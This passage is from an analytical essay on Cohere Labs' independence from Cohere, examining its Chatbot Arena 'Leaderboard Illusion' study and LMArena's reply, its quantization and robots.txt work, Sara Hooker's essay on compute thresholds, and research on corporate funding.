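
The six papers at the top of the list date from 12 September to 26 October 2026. Judging by their titles and topic labels, one is a product report, meaning that its title names something Cohere sells. Three are related to products, meaning that their subjects match what a Cohere product does. The other two have no evident product use.

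The product report is about North Small Translate, a translation model that Cohere sells, and its title includes the phrase "cost-effective translation". The three related papers cover teams of coding agents, the kinds of task that agents automate, and speech understanding. Cohere sells agents through North and speech recognition through Transcribe. The other two papers are AFRIGUARD, on getting models to refuse unsafe requests in African languages, and CulturalRiddles, labelled "multilingual" and "human feedback".

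Six titles are too few to show a trend, and someone else might sort them differently. For example, a company that sells to governments could well want its models to give safer answers in African languages. Still, two or three of these papers would be odd choices for a team that worked only on products.

### The study of Chatbot Arena

In April 2025 the lab published its best-known criticism of other companies, a study of Chatbot Arena, then the most popular public ranking of AI models. Visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from the results of their matches. Each AI model *i* has a strength π<sub>i</sub>, and the probability that it beats model *j* is π<sub>i</sub> / (π<sub>i</sub> + π<sub>j</sub>). The site can therefore rank two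 models that have never been compared directly, as long as they have opponents in common.

Developers could also test unreleased models on the site under code names. A company could submit several versions of a model and release the one that scored best, while the other scores stayed private. Even if all the versions were equally good, some would score higher by chance, because each score is based on a limited number of votes. The best of ten scores would therefore be higher on average than a single score, which gives an advantage to companies that test more versions.

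For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. To find the private tests, they collected 5,800 contests from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 private versions to Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, 10 to Google, one to the startup Reka and none to academic labs. They acknowledge that these counts are approximate, because models can be wrong about who made them.

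The study also found large differences in how much data developers got from the site. Google received an estimated 19.2% of it and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in 34% of contests, while no Reka model appeared in more than 3.3%. The site had also almost stopped showing 205 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired.

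Such data is valuable because users often repeat questions. About 7% of those asked in December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025. To estimate the benefit, the researchers trained three copies of a small model from Cohere's Command family, using Chatbot Arena data for none, 30% or 70% of the training examples. An AI judge then compared each copy's answers with those of a small Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions taken from the site. The Command model's win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 42.7% at the 30% share and 49.9% at the 70% share. The improvement did not extend to MMLU, a test of general knowledge, on which the model's scores fell slightly.

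The researchers also tried private testing themselves. They submitted two identical copies of a small Aya model that can interpret images. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Aya model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

### Cohere's part in the study, and the reply

Seven of the 13 authors worked at Cohere Labs, including Hooker and Fadaee, and an eighth worked elsewhere at Cohere. The other five were at universities and the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit. Their involvement gave the study some protection, because Cohere could not have stopped or softened it without people outside the company knowing.

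The paper is fairly open about Cohere's interest. It states that some of its authors had submitted Command and Aya models to Chatbot Arena, and that the project began when they noticed that the site showed one of the Aya models less often than proprietary models. It also reports that Cohere had four private versions on the site in early 2025. It says these were part of the paper's experiments and that Cohere had never tested privately before.

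LMArena, the company that ran the ranking and is now called Arena, gave a higher number. It wrote in a reply, still on its website, that it had tested nine unreleased Cohere models since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. The two counts may be compatible, because LMArena included models that interpret images and covered a slightly longer period. But someone who read only the study would have thought Cohere used private testing less than it did.

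LMArena also said that open models made up 40.9% of the contests, not the 8.8% given in the study. But the 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. The study reports open-weight models separately, and the two groups together come to 38.5%, close to LMArena's figure.

LMArena's objection to the size of the advantage was stronger. In a simulation, Singh and colleagues had found that testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. LMArena pointed out that this number depends on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers had chosen themselves. LMArena itself estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as people voted on the released model. It also noted that the scores of the two identical Aya models were within each other's margins of error.

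These two estimates measure different things. LMArena's figure covers only luck, which more votes will correct. In the simulation, voters actually like some versions more than others, so a developer that picks the best one keeps the gain. LMArena sees letting developers do this as a service, because it helps them find their best model. Singh and colleagues see it as a way to tune a model to one audience, and their training experiment suggests that this can happen without the model getting better at much else. One weakness of that experiment, which LMArena also raised, is that the judge was an AI system rather than the site's human voters.

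LMArena also denied that its testing policy was secret. By April 2024 it had said publicly that developers could test unreleased models anonymously (quoted in Willison, 2024). But in its reply it promised to "explicitly state" in future that everyone could test several versions, which suggests that the earlier policy had not made this clear. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) was disappointed that LMArena's first responses on social media skipped the study's most interesting point, that companies could test dozens of models and publish only the best score.

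LMArena later added the promised sentence about testing several versions to its *Chatbot Arena Policy*. Under that policy, it still shared the results of unreleased models privately with their developers and then removed the models, so it had not adopted the study's first recommendation, to publish every score. By April 2026, Arena also required developers to confirm in writing that the model they released was the one they had tested. That rule probably had more to do with Meta's entering a customised version of Llama 4 than with the study. Three weeks before the study appeared, LMArena said it was updating its policies because of Meta's entry (Willison, 2025).

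After publishing *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the lab corrected its figures for Google's private tests, according to Hemmadi (2025) in *Tech firms are gaming the most popular ranking of AI models*. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, later accepted the study. The conference abstract specifies that the largest training gain was on ArenaHard, which partly addresses LMArena's objection. It also refers to "one provider" and "the top two providers" where the earlier abstract named Meta, Google and OpenAI. It is unclear who wanted the names removed. The main findings did not change.

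### Criticising rivals and criticising Cohere

The study is good evidence that the lab could do ambitious work with no direct use in a product. The researchers had access to a Command base model and to nearly 200,000 conversations that Cohere had received through Chatbot Arena. Cohere also let them publish a paper that was likely to annoy LMArena and some of the largest companies in the industry.

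It is much weaker evidence that the lab could have published against Cohere's wishes, because Cohere had little reason to object. Hemmadi reported that Command A was 19th in the ranking at the time, and that Nick Frosst had already said the test did not show whether a model suited business customers. A study that made the ranking look unreliable therefore helped Cohere. The reforms that Singh and colleagues proposed would also have helped it, by giving more exposure to open-weight models, which included Cohere's entries. An ordinary company department might have published the same paper. Cohere Labs lists it first among the research on its main web page, which suggests that the company did not find it awkward.

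A paper that criticised Cohere would be a better test, since the lab and the company would then want different things. One candidate is *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* by Marchisio and colleagues (2024), who included Hooker and other Cohere researchers. Quantization means storing a model's parameters less precisely so that it is cheaper to run. The researchers tested this on Command and Aya models and found that it did more harm than automatic tests suggested, especially in languages that do not use the Latin alphabet. In Japanese, human evaluators reported a 16% drop where automatic tests showed an average drop of 1.7%. Customers who run compressed models would want to know this. But the problem affects the whole industry, and Cohere could use the result to improve its own models, so publishing it probably did the company little harm.

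Hooker's work on web data was more directly relevant to a claim Cohere had made about itself. In 2023, Gomez told VentureBeat that Cohere strictly followed robots.txt, a file in which website owners can ask not to have their pages collected. Hooker discussed a forthcoming study of these files in Carnegie Council's *Responsible AI & the Ethical Trade-offs of Large Models, with Sara Hooker* (2024). She said that many more websites were using them, and that the system put a lot of pressure on website owners, who first had to know it existed. If she was right, a developer can obey every robots.txt file and still collect pages from people who would have refused. That would include Cohere, though Hooker did not single the company out.

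Neither case involves a serious conflict. A harder test would be a paper showing that Command was unsafe for a use Cohere was selling it for, or that the company had trained on data it should not have used. The lab is not known to have published such a paper, which could mean that Cohere would not allow it, that the researchers never looked for such problems, or that they found nothing to report.

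### Regulation and extinction risk

A lab's policy research can also help or hurt its parent company. In July 2024, Hooker published *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, an essay about laws that target AI models based on how much computation was used to train them. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>.

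Hooker argued that such thresholds were short-sighted and would probably fail to reduce risk. The relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, because better data and training methods let small models match older, larger ones. She also observed that no model then in use met the American threshold, so the rule addressed speculative future dangers rather than harms from existing models. Defenders of thresholds usually argue that regulators can measure computation before a model is finished and use it to decide which models to examine more closely, so a threshold can be useful even if it is a poor measure of risk.

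Hooker's priorities were close to those of Cohere's leaders. She told Carnegie Council it was good that some people worked on existential risk, but that the subject had "dominated the conversation" and might be getting too many resources. She was more worried about misinformation and about people AI models served badly. Gomez had told VentureBeat much the same in 2023, ranking existential risk below false information and the use of AI where the stakes were too high.

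In the same interview, VentureBeat asked about a survey in which 42% of chief executives thought AI could lead to human extinction within ten years. Martin Kon, then Cohere's president, replied that he had never heard this from the executives he spoke to, who were concerned about problems like bias. He then cited Hooker and her team, saying their work was about "those risks that are happening today". Kon used the lab's choice of subjects to support the company's view of which risks mattered, while the lab was calling itself a non-profit. However, his description of the lab's work was broadly fair, and even an independent lab cannot stop a company from citing it.

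None of this shows that Cohere influenced Hooker's conclusions. Before she joined the company, she had written *The Hardware Lottery*, about how the available chips determine which ideas succeed in AI, and by her own account she had worked on bias in models since early in her career. Cohere's influence may have come earlier, when the founders chose someone to run the lab, because they would have had no need to interfere later if they hired a researcher who already shared their outlook.

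It is also unclear whether the essay served Cohere's commercial interests. High thresholds apply first to the companies that train the largest models, such as OpenAI and Google, and would probably have spared Cohere some obligations. Rules based on how people use a model might have affected the company more. Gomez said that Cohere was already acting in line with the intent of the draft AI Act, but he was speaking months before negotiators agreed on the threshold, so his comments do not establish what the company wanted.

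### Research on the future of work

The lab has since taken up a subject closer to Cohere's business. In late 2026, the company's website listed "Future(s) of Work" among the lab's research topics, with the question "How will AI change the way we work?" It also featured an article called *The future of work debate has an evidence problem*. Cohere Labs lists a recent paper on the supply of tasks that AI agents automate, which is labeled "economics" and may belong to the same project.

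Cohere has a direct interest in the answer, because businesses buy North to automate office work. Evidence that agents make employees more productive would help Cohere sell North, while evidence that they replace junior staff could worry governments, including one that has made its investment in Cohere conditional on new jobs. The project could therefore test the lab's independence better than the Chatbot Arena study did. The strongest test would be a study of Cohere's own customers that counted jobs lost as well as hours saved, because the company could block it by refusing access to the data.

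### Research on company funding

Studies of corporate influence on AI research mostly concern universities. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) compares technology companies' funding of academics with the methods of the tobacco industry. It argues that companies fund academics to appear socially responsible, to influence which questions researchers ask and to find academics receptive to their views. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane and colleagues, 2022) examines 100 highly cited papers and finds increasingly close ties to technology companies. Only 15% of the papers explained how the work met a need in society, and 1% discussed possible harms.

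These findings apply only partly to Cohere Labs. Birhane and colleagues did not show that company money caused the neglect of social questions, and the lab's work on neglected languages is an exception to the pattern they found. The tobacco comparison depends on professors who appear independent while taking a company's money, whereas Cohere Labs openly belongs to Cohere. But two of the mechanisms Abdalla and Abdalla describe could operate there, since the lab improves the company's image and Cohere chooses who leads it.

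Better evidence would come from inside the lab. Cohere advertises the freedom to publish but has no known public policy on who reviews the lab's papers, how long a review can take or whether a researcher can appeal. No former employee is known to have publicly described a paper that the company delayed or stopped. People who leave a company often have legal and professional reasons to keep quiet, so such a dispute could have happened without becoming public. A dispute at Google became public in 2020 largely because Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, objected and lost her job. Managers had told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or take the Google authors' names off it.
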